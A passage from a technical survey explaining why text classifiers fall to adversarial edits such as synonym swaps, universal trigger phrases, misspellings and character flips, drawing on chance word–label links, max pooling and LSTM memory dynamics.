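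Accumulation also doesn't distinguish mistaken reactions from correct ones. A sentiment classifier has to respond strongly to some small movements in the embedding space, such as the one from "bad" to "good". A model that ignored every movement of that length would be robust to synonym swaps but useless for classifying reviews. The strong response is a mistake when the swap is from "this" to "that", and its size alone doesn't explain how a word that expresses no opinion came to affect the prediction.

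## The view that classifiers learn accidental links between words and labels

A neutral word can gain influence over a classifier's predictions by chance. For example, a collection of 25,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, might include 25 that contain a particular word unrelated to quality. If each of those 25 reviews is equally likely to be positive or negative, there is about a 21% chance that 15 or more are positive. The word would then be at least 50% more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, and nothing in the data would show that the difference was due to chance.

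A vocabulary of 20,000 words contains many words like this. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, call them spurious tokens and regard them as a cause of adversarial examples in text. In their example, "definitely" happens to occur more often in positive reviews and its synonym "certainly" doesn't, so an attacker can replace every "certainly" in a negative review with "definitely" and push the classifier's prediction towards "positive" without changing the review's opinion.

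The best argument for this view comes from naive Bayes, a classifier with no word vectors, hidden layers or recurrent state. It counts how often each word occurs in each class, turns the counts into weights and adds up the weights of the words in a text. A synonym search by Kuleshov and colleagues still cut its accuracy on Yelp reviews from 88.0% to 44.5%. This can only happen if words that the search treats as synonyms have different weights, and those weights come straight from the training counts.

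### How chance produces spurious tokens

The theory starts with an artificial source that generates D texts. For each text, the source picks class 1 ("positive") or class 0 ("negative") with equal probability, then draws tokens at random from a vocabulary. An informative token, such as "wonderful", has different probabilities in the two classes, while an uninformative token has the same probability p in both.

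The classifier has to estimate these probabilities from the training texts. If p̂₁ and p̂₀ are its estimates for a token in the positive and negative class, the token's empirical log-ratio is

δ = log(p̂₁ / p̂₀).

The true log-ratio of an uninformative token is zero, but its estimate δ is almost never exactly zero. Naive Bayes uses δ as the token's weight, so adding the token to a text moves the margin towards "positive" by δ. An uninformative token is spurious if δ exceeds a threshold γ. With γ = 0.4, a token is spurious if its estimated probability is at least about 1.5 times as high in positive texts as in negative ones, as in the split of 15 to 10 above.

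The expected number of spurious tokens follows in five steps.

1. Suppose D₁ of the texts are positive. The number of them that contain the token follows a binomial distribution, so p̂₁ has variance p(1 − p)/D₁.
2. Near p, the logarithm has slope 1/p. Taking the logarithm therefore divides the variance by p², which leaves (1/D₁)(1/p − 1).
3. The log-ratio is the difference between two independent logarithms, so their variances add. If the token occurs often enough, δ is roughly normally distributed around zero.
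4. If δ has standard deviation σ, it exceeds γ with probability 1 − Φ(γ/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
5. Adding this probability over all V uninformative tokens gives the expected number of spurious ones.

Kuleshov and colleagues conclude that the expected number is at least

V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1),

where p is now the highest probability that any uninformative token has. Rarer tokens have more variable log-ratios and cross the threshold more often, so the formula is a lower bound.

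The paper uses D for the number of texts in its description of the model, but for the number of words in its proof. In the calculation here, D is the number of texts and p is the share of texts that contain the word. This fits the version of Naive Bayes in the experiments, which records only whether a word occurs in a text.

Let V be 20,000, p be 0.001 and γ be 0.4. With 25,000 training texts, as in IMDB's training set, σ is about 0.2. The threshold is then two standard deviations above zero, and about 2.3% of the tokens exceed it, so about 455 spurious tokens favour "positive". By symmetry, as many favour "negative". With 250,000 texts, σ falls to about 0.063 and the threshold is more than six standard deviations above zero, so practically no spurious tokens remain.

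These figures are very conservative. If each class has D/2 texts, steps 2 and 3 give a variance of (4/D)(1/p − 1), four times the value in the published bound.

| Training texts | Texts containing each word | Spurious tokens, published bound | Spurious tokens, full variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 25 | about 455 | about 3,170 |
| 250,000 | 250 | practically none | about 16 |

The variance depends almost entirely on how many texts contain the word. Ten times as much data makes the estimate for every existing word more reliable, but it also adds new words that occur only a few times. The example keeps the vocabulary fixed, so it overstates the benefit of more data.

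### From spurious tokens to flipped labels

An attacker who can insert words needs only the most one-sided tokens in the vocabulary. In the example with σ = 0.2, the largest of 20,000 log-ratios exceeds 0.72 with 95% probability. If a review's informative words favour "negative" by a total of 2.0, three insertions of that token are enough to flip the label. Kuleshov and colleagues prove a general bound in which the number of insertions needed rises with the amount of real evidence in the text and falls as the log-ratios become more variable. A larger vocabulary also helps the attacker, but the effect grows slowly. With 200,000 words, the 0.72 threshold would rise only to about 0.83.

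Synonym swaps give the attacker less choice, since each word has only a few substitutes. But a good swap both removes a word that happens to favour the correct label and adds one that happens to favour the wrong label. The change in the margin is the difference between two chance log-ratios, so its variance is twice that of a single log-ratio.

An attacker can overcome a margin of 2.0 with eight swaps that each reduce it by at least 0.25. With σ = 0.2, a single random synonym gives a reduction that large about 19% of the time, and the best of five synonyms does so about 65% of the time. In a sentence with 16 neutral words, the probability that at least eight of them have such a synonym is about 0.5% if each word has one synonym and 93% if each has five. Because the model is equally noisy in both cases, the difference comes from the attacker's freedom to choose. This fits the earlier finding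 that random swaps do far less damage than chosen ones.

Both results rest on the assumption that adding a spurious token raises the score of the wrong class by at least γ. This is true by construction for Naive Bayes, because the log-ratio is the weight. Kuleshov and colleagues cite their own experiments for neural networks, but those measure accuracy under attack and don't isolate the effect of individual spurious tokens.

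Networks may also behave differently because their words share parameters. A network that averages fixed word vectors of 300 numbers and applies a single layer to the result has 300 weights per label, so it can't store a separate log-ratio for each of 20,000 words. If "certainly" and "definitely" have nearly the same vector, they have nearly the same effect, whatever their counts. A network that also trains its word vectors, as Kim's did, can learn accidental links more easily, because each word's 300 numbers change when the word occurs in a training text.

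### Chance links and real but irrelevant ones

Some neutral words are more common in one class. If an actor has appeared in several bad films, for example, his name may occur mostly in negative reviews. "Horrific" may describe the events in a well-made war film, whereas "terrible" is more often a verdict on the film itself. This could help explain why "horrific acting" moved Alzantot and colleagues' network towards "positive", though nobody has checked the word counts for that example. Kuleshov and colleagues mention that "awfully" can go with "great" as well as "bad", and that spam emails may mention dogs more often than cats.

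More data from the same source weakens chance links and confirms real ones. Suppose 55% of the texts containing a word are positive, which gives a true log-ratio of 0.2. The z-score in the table measures how far the observed share is from an even split, in standard errors.

| Texts containing the word | Typical chance error in the log-ratio | Expected z-score for the 55% word |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
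| 250 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 5.0 |

A real link between a word and a label can be hard to distinguish from chance in 25 texts but clear in 2,500. *Competency Problems* (2021) proves more generally that, if there is any bias in how the data is collected, statistically significant links between single words and labels become more likely as the dataset grows.

*Competency Problems* assumes that in a true test of language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label, so it counts even the link between "amazing" and positive reviews as spurious. This definition of a spurious link is too broad for sentiment analysis, because "amazing" is real evidence of praise, even if a reader needs the rest of the sentence to be sure.

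Researchers can use the z-score to look for real links. *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset for judging statements of everyday knowledge, includes such a check on 3,852 words. After correcting for testing so many words at once, the check flags only words about four and a half standard errors or more from the expected share. It flagged 83, when chance would rarely produce even one. But the test is too strict to find the chance links in Kuleshov and colleagues' theory, because a word with a 15 to 10 split has a z-score of only 1. A dataset can therefore pass this kind of audit and still contain hundreds of words that are useful to an attacker.

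Real but irrelevant links are also easy to create. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, filtered so that every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative review does. The model learns to predict "positive" when a review mentions the ambiance. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) uses training sets in which 70% or 90% of the texts are long romances or short thrillers, then tests only on short romances and long thrillers. Collecting ten times as many texts in the same way would not weaken either link.

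### Links in the data and links in the model

A network doesn't necessarily use an association just because it is strong in the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested whether BERT uses such associations. A language model proposed surface patterns, such as the presence of a particular word. Ravuru and Srivastava kept those associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, which removes most chance links. A language model then edited each pattern out of a sample of texts while trying to preserve the meaning, and a second one checked the result. If BERT relied on a pattern, removing it should lower BERT's probability for the associated label.

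MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On this dataset, BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns, including negation in the second sentence, which is associated with contradiction. Removing the other pattern had no reliable effect, even though the odds of its label were ten times as high when the pattern was present (an odds ratio of 10).

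Ravuru and Srivastava could test five sentiment patterns for SST-2 and eight for IMDB, and BERT relied on none of them. Their average odds ratios were about 5, but removing a pattern changed the average probability by less than one percentage point. The patterns consisted of sentiment words, so an edit that preserved the opinion would often replace one expression of praise or criticism with another. The test therefore shows that ordinary rewording hardly affects BERT. It doesn't show that BERT ignores neutral words, or that a search couldn't find a harmful synonym. The sentiment results also come from a single training run. Still, they count against treating a word's log-ratio as a direct measure of its effect on a network.

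### Why attackers' substitutes tend to be rare

If chance links matter, harmful substitutes should tend to be rare words, since the fewer texts a word occurs in, the further its log-ratio strays from zero. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often replaced words and their substitutes occur in the training texts. In the genetic attack on an LSTM trained on IMDB, a replaced word typically occurred about 490 times and its substitute about 27 times, leaving out substitutes that never occurred. On SST-2, the figures were about 74 and 22. (These are geometric means, converted from the average logarithms that Mozes and colleagues give.)

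Random swaps also cause this drop in word frequency, because common words have many rare synonyms, so the drop isn't in itself evidence for spurious tokens. On IMDB, random synonyms from WordNet replaced words that typically occurred 2,000 times with words that occurred about 81 times.

Two of the simpler attacks in the same experiments allow a fairer test. Both pick random words to replace and take the substitutes from WordNet, but one uses a random synonym and the other uses the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most. The table shows how often the substitutes typically occurred in the training texts, again excluding words that never occurred there.

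| Model and reviews | Random synonym | Most harmful synonym |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 81 | 25 |
| CNN, IMDB | 81 | 49 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 45 | 30 |
| CNN, SST-2 | 45 | 33 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 81 | 81 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 55 | 55 |

On IMDB, random synonyms lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 83.1% to 64.7%, and the most harmful synonyms lowered it to 3.2%. The most harmful synonyms were about a third as common as the random ones. For the CNN, this difference in frequency was smaller. For RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, the most harmful synonyms were no rarer than random ones, perhaps because pretraining exposed it to these words in far more text than the labelled reviews.

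The chance account predicts the pattern found in the two older networks, but so do other accounts. A network may have a poor vector for a word that was rare in its training data, even if the word's counts are balanced across labels. Rare synonyms are also often poor substitutes for the original word. In one of Mozes and colleagues' examples, an attack on RoBERTa changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy".

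Mozes and colleagues also reversed the substitution, replacing rare words in the attacked reviews with the most common words of similar meaning. The LSTM's accuracy on IMDB after the genetic attack rose from 1.2% to 54.9%. Another method, which replaced only words missing from the training vocabulary, each with a random related word, raised accuracy to just 10.9%. This suggests that most of the harm came from words that appeared in the LSTM's training data, but rarely. Some of the recovery must come from restoring the original words.

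A preliminary experiment limited the attacks to substitutes as common as the words they replaced. The attacks became much weaker, but the limit also reduced the number of available substitutes, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage was due to rare words.

### Phrases that work on almost any text

On this view, a spurious token has the same weight wherever it occurs. A few such tokens should therefore be able to flip the predictions for many different texts, and several research groups have found phrases that do.

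Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for three words to put in front of every positive sentence in SST-2, starting from "the the the". They averaged the gradient of the loss for the wrong label over a batch of sentences and used it to estimate which vocabulary words would lower that loss most at each position. They tried the best candidates, kept the most successful combination and repeated the process. Using a sentiment dictionary, they excluded words such as "awful" from the search.

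The search produced the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. For negative sentences, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. A single word could reduce accuracy on positive sentences to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

None of these words expresses an opinion. "Fiennes" is an actor's surname and "Blutarsky" is a character in the film *Animal House*, so a few reviews could easily have linked both to a label. But Wallace and colleagues compared triggers with word counts only for two other tasks, and the results differed.

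The first was SNLI, which also consists of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, contradiction or neither. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than if they were unrelated. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. As a trigger, it reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.15%. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked", which were chosen from the counts alone, reduced the same model's accuracy to between 1% and 4%.

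Simple word counts explain the triggers on SNLI but not those on the question-answering task, where the match was much weaker. Some trigger words, such as "because" for "why" questions, often occurred near the right kind of answer, but others never did. Triggers built from the most strongly associated words worked barely better than inserting the desired wrong answer by itself.

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) uses word counts to attack classifiers that detect unfair clauses in terms of service. It inserts the eight words most associated with fair clauses into unfair ones. These triggers worked, though less well than phrases found with gradients. The ranking gives extra weight to common words to avoid very rare ones, so the links between the chosen words and the fair label are unlikely to be due to chance.

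The links also appear to be stored in the models themselves. *MINIMAL* (2021) derives triggers from a trained sentiment LSTM without the original data. These triggers reduced the model's accuracy on both classes by more than 70%, and that of a second LSTM with different word vectors by more than 50%, as one would expect if both models had learned some of the same patterns from SST. *idSCD* (2026) treats the links between keywords and labels in a trained model as a fingerprint that might reveal which datasets the model was trained on.

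But a trigger word can change predictions without having an accidental link to a label. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) attacked an LSTM that sorts AG News items into four topics. Putting "abandonware" in front of every item lowered its accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%, mostly because the LSTM misclassified items as science and technology. The word means software that its maker no longer supports, so its link to technology is real and relevant. The LSTM failed because it gave that one word more weight than the rest of the item.

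The same experiments are evidence against the idea that each word has a fixed weight. A single adversarial word lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 49.7% at the start of the text, 92.0% in the middle and 88.7% at the end. In Naive Bayes, a word's position makes no difference. A recurrent network may learn a link between a word and a label, but the link's effect on the prediction depends on the word's position and the words around it.

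### Whether more data would help

If the chance account is right, more training data should make common neutral words less useful to an attacker. Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification*. They trained classifiers on between 100 and 10,000 hospital discharge notes to recognise ten diagnoses. The classifiers fed text vectors from BERT into a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

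For every diagnosis, 600 notes were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy that 10,000 notes gave. Chaturvedi and colleagues also examined which words influenced the prediction of diabetes. With 1,000 notes, the most influential words already included "diabetes" and "metformin", a diabetes drug, but generic words such as "with", "and" and "hospital" still had some influence. More notes mainly helped separate the medical terms from the generic ones.

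This fits the theory well. A classifier can learn the informative words from a few hundred texts and become accurate long before the counts for neutral words stabilize, so high accuracy on unedited texts doesn't show that the chance links are gone. But Chaturvedi and colleagues didn't attack their classifiers, so they didn't measure whether the cleaner word weights made the classifiers more robust.

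Yelp is a harder test of the chance account because it has 560,000 training reviews. A neutral word that occurs in one review in 1,000 would occur in 560 of them. To reach a log-ratio of 0.4, it would need a split of about 335 to 225, which is more than four standard deviations from even. A vocabulary of 20,000 such words should contain none that uneven. Yet the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues halved the accuracy of Naive Bayes on Yelp. If they trained it on the full collection, only much rarer words could have become useful to the attack by chance. The attack also required each edited text to be about as probable as the original according to a language model, which works against very rare substitutes. Most of the damage more likely came from real differences in how reviewers use near-synonyms.

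Kuleshov and colleagues' experiments on DNA raise a similar problem. They trained classifiers on 100,000 sequences to tell mouse genes from copies with half their letters changed at random. DNA has four letters, which make only 64 possible three-letter units. With so few units and so many examples, chance should produce almost no spurious tokens. Yet an attack that swapped units with the same biological meaning reduced the accuracy of Naive Bayes from 88.5% to 8.7%. The random changes must have made some units more common in the altered copies, which is a real difference that would remain however much data one collected.

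This view explains misspellings poorly, whether the links come from chance or from real differences. A classifier can learn a misleading weight for a word only if the word occurs in its training data, and "terrbile" probably doesn't. Replacing "terrible" with "terrbile" removes evidence for "negative" without adding learned evidence for "positive". If that alone flips the label, the prediction must have depended heavily on that one word.

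## The view that a decision rests on a few tokens and on how they are encoded

Another explanation, which fits misspellings such as "terrbile" better, is how the networks process text. Pooling and recurrent memory can let a few words decide the label, and a slight change to one of those words can make the encoding lose it entirely.

Misspellings provide the best evidence for this view. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, misspelled up to 30 words in each Yelp review. When they chose the words at random, the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM fell only from 95.9% to 95.4%. When they chose the words that mattered most to the prediction, it fell to 34.5%. The model replaced almost every misspelled word with the same "unknown" vector, so the difference between the two results comes from which words were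 replaced. A synonym attack does not isolate this effect, because it also chooses a substitute for each word.

### How max pooling selects a few windows

A convolutional network with max pooling passes on one number per filter. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, write the pooled value of filter j as

p_j = ReLU(max over i of u_i · f_j),

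where u_i is the window of word vectors that starts at position i and f_j is the filter's set of weights. The final layer receives nothing else. With m filters of width h, the output therefore comes from at most m windows, which cover at most m × h word positions. An edit anywhere else matters only if it creates a window that beats a current winner.

Suppose a network has three filters of width three and classifies the sentence "the acting was terrible and the plot went nowhere". Filters A and B count towards "negative" and filter C towards "positive". The table uses invented scores to show what happens when an attacker replaces "terrible" with "horrific".

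| Filter | Weight in the negative margin | Winning window before | Winning window after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | "acting was terrible", 5.0 | "plot went nowhere", 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | "plot went nowhere", 2.0 | "plot went nowhere", 2.0 |
| C | −1.0 | "the acting was", 0.8 | "was horrific and", 2.5 |

Before the swap, the margin in favour of "negative" is 2.5 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 2.7, or 94% confidence. Afterwards it is 0.75 + 1.0 − 2.5 = −0.75, so the label becomes "positive" with 68% confidence. Filter A's output fell because the swap removed its strongest window and left a much weaker one as the maximum, while filter C's output rose because a new window scored highest.

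The limit of m × h positions restricts only small networks. Kim's network has 100 filters for each of three widths, so its winning windows could cover 1,200 positions, far more than the 215 words of an average IMDB review. A network with ten filters of width three could use at most 30 of those words.

Many of the winning windows don't matter, however, because every filter has a highest score even in a text that contains nothing like the phrases it detects. Jacovi and colleagues gave each filter a threshold, above which the label it favours matched the network's prediction at least 75% of the time, and set all pooled values below the threshold to zero. On MR, this removed about 44% of pooled values and slightly improved accuracy.

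The same work shows how near-synonyms can get different scores. A filter's score for a window is the sum of its scores for the individual words. In a filter that detects praise of electronic products, "still working perfect" scored 6.42 and "still working great" scored 5.45, because "perfect" adds 3.62 in the third position and "great" adds only 2.65. Changing the word before "useful" also changed the score in another filter, where "is extremely useful" scored 9.5 and "is not useful" scored 2.86, because "not" contributes −3.4.

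Training constrains these word scores only for combinations that occur. On average, a filter's highest-scoring window in real reviews scored 30% less than the best combination of words from the whole vocabulary. For one filter, the best real phrase was "poorly designed junk", which scored 7.31, and the best artificial one was "poorly displaying landfill", which scored 10.28. If a word rarely appears next to other high-scoring words, its window seldom scores highest, so the word's own score hardly affects the training loss and can stay high by accident. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this by inserting odd phrases, but they didn't test it. This suggests a different explanation for nonsense triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes", whose words may have high scores that training never corrected, even though they have no link to a label in the data.

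A window's score is also an unreliable guide to its importance. *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) describes a network like Kim's that keeps each filter's second-highest score, or a lower one, instead of the highest. Accuracy went up and down without a pattern as the network used lower-ranked windows, but it should have fallen steadily if the top window alone held the evidence. Reviewers often repeat their verdict, so a lower-ranked window may be as useful as the top one.

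Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, removed about 1% of the words from IMDB reviews, at most three in an average review. They made 100 versions of each of 100 reviews and used a second network to pick the 100 versions most likely to fool a max-pooling CNN. They report that the CNN's accuracy fell from 97% on IMDB to 54% on those versions. The 54% isn't an ordinary accuracy under attack, because it covers only the selected versions, many of which could come from the same review. Removing up to 15% of the words lowered accuracy no more than removing 1% did.

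A more representative figure comes from a preliminary step in which Samadi and Sullivan removed ten random words from each of 99,000 copies of reviews. The CNN's prediction became wrong for 12,873 of them, or 13%. They conclude that nouns and verbs matter most, because 81.7% of the deletions that caused errors included a noun and 77.5% included a verb. But if a fifth of the words in a review are nouns, ten random words will include at least one noun 89% of the time, so the 81.7% figure doesn't show that nouns have special influence.

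### Gates, memory and position

In an LSTM, one word can dominate the memory mainly by erasing what came before it. The proposed update lies between −1 and 1, and the input gate can only shrink it, so the update can raise or lower a memory entry by at most 1. But a forget gate near 0 can erase an entry of any size.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an entry holds −1.5 after several complaints. An ordinary word with a forget gate of 0.98, an input gate of 0.1 and an update of 0.3 changes it to −1.44. A single word with a forget gate of 0.2, an input gate of 0.9 and an update of 0.9 reverses the evidence, changing the entry from −1.5 to +0.51.

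A word's influence also depends on how the classifier uses the states. An example is a 200-word review in which the forget gate is fixed at 0.9, the output gate is ignored, and a word adds 1 to the memory. If the classifier uses only the last state, the final word contributes 1 and a word 50 places earlier contributes 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If the classifier averages all the states, nearly every word contributes about 0.05, because its fading effect appears in many states. The final word affects only one state, so it contributes 0.005.

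In *Why and when should you pool?* (2020), Maini, Kolluru and colleagues measured this effect in bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions. Without pooling, the classifier uses the last state from each direction, so it should give more weight to words at both ends of the text. The researchers surrounded film reviews with random Wikipedia sentences until two-thirds of the words came from Wikipedia, then trained and tested networks on these padded reviews. The table shows accuracy after training on 10,000 reviews.

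| States used by the classifier | Review alone | Review at the end | Review in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state in each direction | 86.6% | 85.9% | 50.3% |
| Average of all states | 87.1% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| Maximum of each entry | 87.8% | 87.2% | 86.0% |

The network without pooling did no better than guessing when the review was in the middle. When trained on only 1,000 reviews, it reached almost 100% accuracy on those reviews while the training signal in the middle of the text was still about a thousandth of the signal at the end. It could fit its training data using the first and last few words.

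An attacker who knows that a network works this way should edit the ends of a text. Behjati and colleagues' results fit this only partly, since their adversarial word had a large effect at the start of a news item but little at the end. Averaging is vulnerable to the padding, because the review then supplies only a third of the averaged states. Maini and colleagues found that when the padding appeared only at test time, accuracy dropped sharply with averaging and much less with max pooling.

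These results come from fairly small training sets. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained on larger collections, including 500,000 Yelp reviews, use the text much more evenly. In their LSTM, positive words push the state one way along a line, negative words push it the other way, and neutral words barely move it. Between pushes, the state decays over about 1,000 words, so the first word of an average 175-word review still has about 84% of its effect at the end.

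If this is right, a trained sentiment LSTM mostly counts positive and negative words, and no single word dominates. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still describes sentiment networks this way. But the analysis behind this view approximates the network near states where no word is coming in, so it leaves out a particular word's ability to close the forget gate and erase the memory. The approximation was off by only about 10% per step, so most words can't be doing this, but a few could.

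Maheswaranathan and colleagues sorted words into positive, negative and neutral by their weights in a simple bag-of-words classifier, so an actor's surname that happened to appear mostly in negative reviews would have counted as a negative word. Their finding that neutral words have little effect is therefore compatible with the view that networks learn accidental links between words and sentiment.

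The counting account also explains why word order adds so little accuracy. In the same experiments, the bag-of-words classifier reached 88.5% on IMDB and the LSTM 86.9%. The LSTM did better on Yelp, with 95.1% against 93.4%, and the two were almost equal on SST.

Negation is the clearest example of what a classifier loses by ignoring word order. Suppose each word has a fixed score, positive for "good" and negative for "bad". To make "not good" negative, "not" needs a negative score large enough to outweigh "good", but to make "not bad" positive, it needs a positive score, so no single score works for both. A hidden layer can solve these two-word cases by responding to the combination of words, but without word order it can't determine whether "not" applies to "good" or "bad" in a text that contains all three words.

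In a recurrent network, one word can change the effect of the words that follow it. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) includes an artificial task in which "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four words and "extremely" strengthens that of the next one. The trained network kept its running total of sentiment along a line, as in the real sentiment task. It stored the effects of the modifiers in separate parts of its state, and these effects faded after the right number of words. So an edit to one short word can change the contribution of several others.

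### Predictions from a few leftover words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested how few words a model needs to keep its prediction. Their method, input reduction, scores each word by the effect of deleting it, as TextFooler does, but removes the least important word instead of replacing the most important one. It then recalculates the scores and repeats the process as long as the label stays the same. To save time, it estimates the scores from the gradient. A beam search tries several orders of deletion to find the shortest text that keeps the label.

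The main experiments covered answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The shortened questions and sentences averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words. One question about a passage, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

People did much worse on the shortened versions. On questions about passages, their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 80.6 to 31.7. When asked to choose between the model's shortened version and a random one of the same length, they picked each about half the time. Feng and colleagues attribute the model's behaviour to overconfidence, because ordinary training never trains a model to give low confidence on meaningless inputs. They report similar results for film reviews but give no figures.

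Input reduction shows that a few words can be enough for a prediction, but not that changing those words in the full text would change the prediction. Suppose ten words each add 0.4 to the margin for "negative". Any one of them alone gives the label "negative", but an attacker would have to neutralise all ten to bring the margin to zero.

A model can also be highly confident about the few words left after deletion simply because it averages word vectors. If "terrible" scores −5 and the other nine words in a review score 0, the average is −0.5 for the whole review but −5 for "terrible" alone. Deleting the neutral words therefore makes the model more confident without adding any information about the film. This is often reasonable in sentiment analysis, because "terrible" is a fair summary of a bad review, but a question reduced to "did" no longer conveys what was asked.

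The experiments show that models can be too insensitive to edits as well as too sensitive. Given a passage that says where two football teams practised, the model still gave the right answer for the Broncos, with the same confidence, after the word "Broncos" was removed from the question. A model that ignores such a word will also miss edits that change the meaning.

The importance of a word can change abruptly when another word disappears. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. An attack such as TextFooler, which ranks the words once at the start, may therefore be using an outdated ranking by its second or third swap. This may partly explain why Yoo and colleagues' greedy search, which reconsiders every word, found more harmful edits.

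To learn which words a prediction depends on, a researcher has to find the smallest deletion that changes it. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) describes such a search on a bidirectional LSTM. One hotel review in the paper praises the room, staff and location but complains about the price and the internet charge. A human reader's verdict on such a review would also depend on a few phrases.

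### Misspellings as unknown words

DeepWordBug, an attack by Gao and colleagues, has two steps, the first of which ranks the words in a text using only the model's output scores. One way to rank them is to replace each word with the unknown token and record how far the score for the current label falls. Another, suited to recurrent networks, compares the score for the text up to and including a word with the score for the text before it. A third compares the score for the text from the word onward with the score for the text after it. A combined ranking adds the differences from the second and third methods.

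The attack then changes each top word by swapping two neighbouring letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. It rarely has to check the result, because a random change almost always produces a word that is not in the model's dictionary. There are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, and a dictionary seldom has more than 50,000 entries.

The table gives accuracy after at most 30 character edits, using the combined ranking for the LSTM and the replacement ranking for the CNN. The CNN takes single characters as input, so each edit changes one of its tokens.

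| Model and texts | Unedited | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM, AG News | 90.5% | 89.3% | 24.8% |
| Word-level LSTM, Amazon reviews | 95.5% | 93.9% | 36.2% |
| Character-level CNN, AG News | 90.0% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Character-level CNN, Amazon reviews | 95.2% | 93.4% | 46.4% |

For the word-level model, each of the thirty edits can destroy a whole word. AG News items average about 41 words, so the attack can remove nearly three-quarters of the text. In an average Amazon review, it can remove a little over a third. The published algorithm also uses its whole edit budget, even if the label has already flipped.

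An accuracy of 24.8% is about what guessing would give with four equally common topics, which is unsurprising for a model that has lost most of its input. It is more surprising that the same number of random edits, used as a control, lowered accuracy by only about one point. Either ten words are usually enough to identify a news topic, or the random edits changed fewer words than allowed.

On Amazon reviews, which have two labels, the LSTM's accuracy fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. The attack removes the words that support the correct label and leaves the others, so a positive review loses its praise but keeps its complaints. Losing evidence at random would not push accuracy below chance. Misspelling a negation can have an even stronger effect. In Jacovi and colleagues' filter, "is not useful" scored 2.86. If "not" became an unknown word with a score of 0, the phrase would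 score 6.26 and count as praise.

Further tests support the unknown-word explanation. Replacing, inserting and deleting letters all worked about equally well, as expected if every misspelling becomes the same vector. Training with dictionaries of 5,000 to 20,000 words made little difference. Misspelled texts made for one LSTM also reduced the accuracy of other LSTMs to between 20% and 50%, even when those models used different word vectors, because they lost the same important words.

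Choosing words by the size of the gradient was much less effective and left the LSTM at 86.9% accuracy on Amazon reviews. A misspelling moves a word's vector to the vector for unknown words, and the gradient was a poor guide to the effect of such large movements, as in Lei and colleagues' experiment.

### Letter flips in character-level models

Character-level models are also easy to fool, even though they have no unknown words. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that uses convolutional filters to build a vector for each word from its letters, then passes these vectors to an LSTM.

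The network represents each letter as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that letter. Changing the letter *a* to *b* subtracts 1 at the position for *a* and adds 1 at the position for *b*. To a first approximation, the loss J then changes by

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the two entries in the list. A single gradient calculation supplies these derivatives for every letter, so with a 26-letter alphabet HotFlip can rank all 5,000 possible flips in a text of 200 letters at once. It recalculates the gradient after every flip and uses beam search to find harmful combinations.

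On AG News, the attack succeeded on 98.2% of the texts while changing at most 10% of the characters. In one news item about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the model's prediction from "world", with 57% confidence, to "science and technology", with 95% confidence. The edits had little effect on people, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that character-level representations are fragile because they are dense. A word-level model maps every misspelling to the same vector, while a character-level model computes a vector for any string of letters, and that vector may lie close to those of other real words. One edit turned "local" into "loral", whose nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral", and another turned "talk" into "taln", whose nearest neighbours included "tall" and "tale". An edit can thus replace a word's evidence with that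 of an unrelated word, which may do more harm than removing the evidence.

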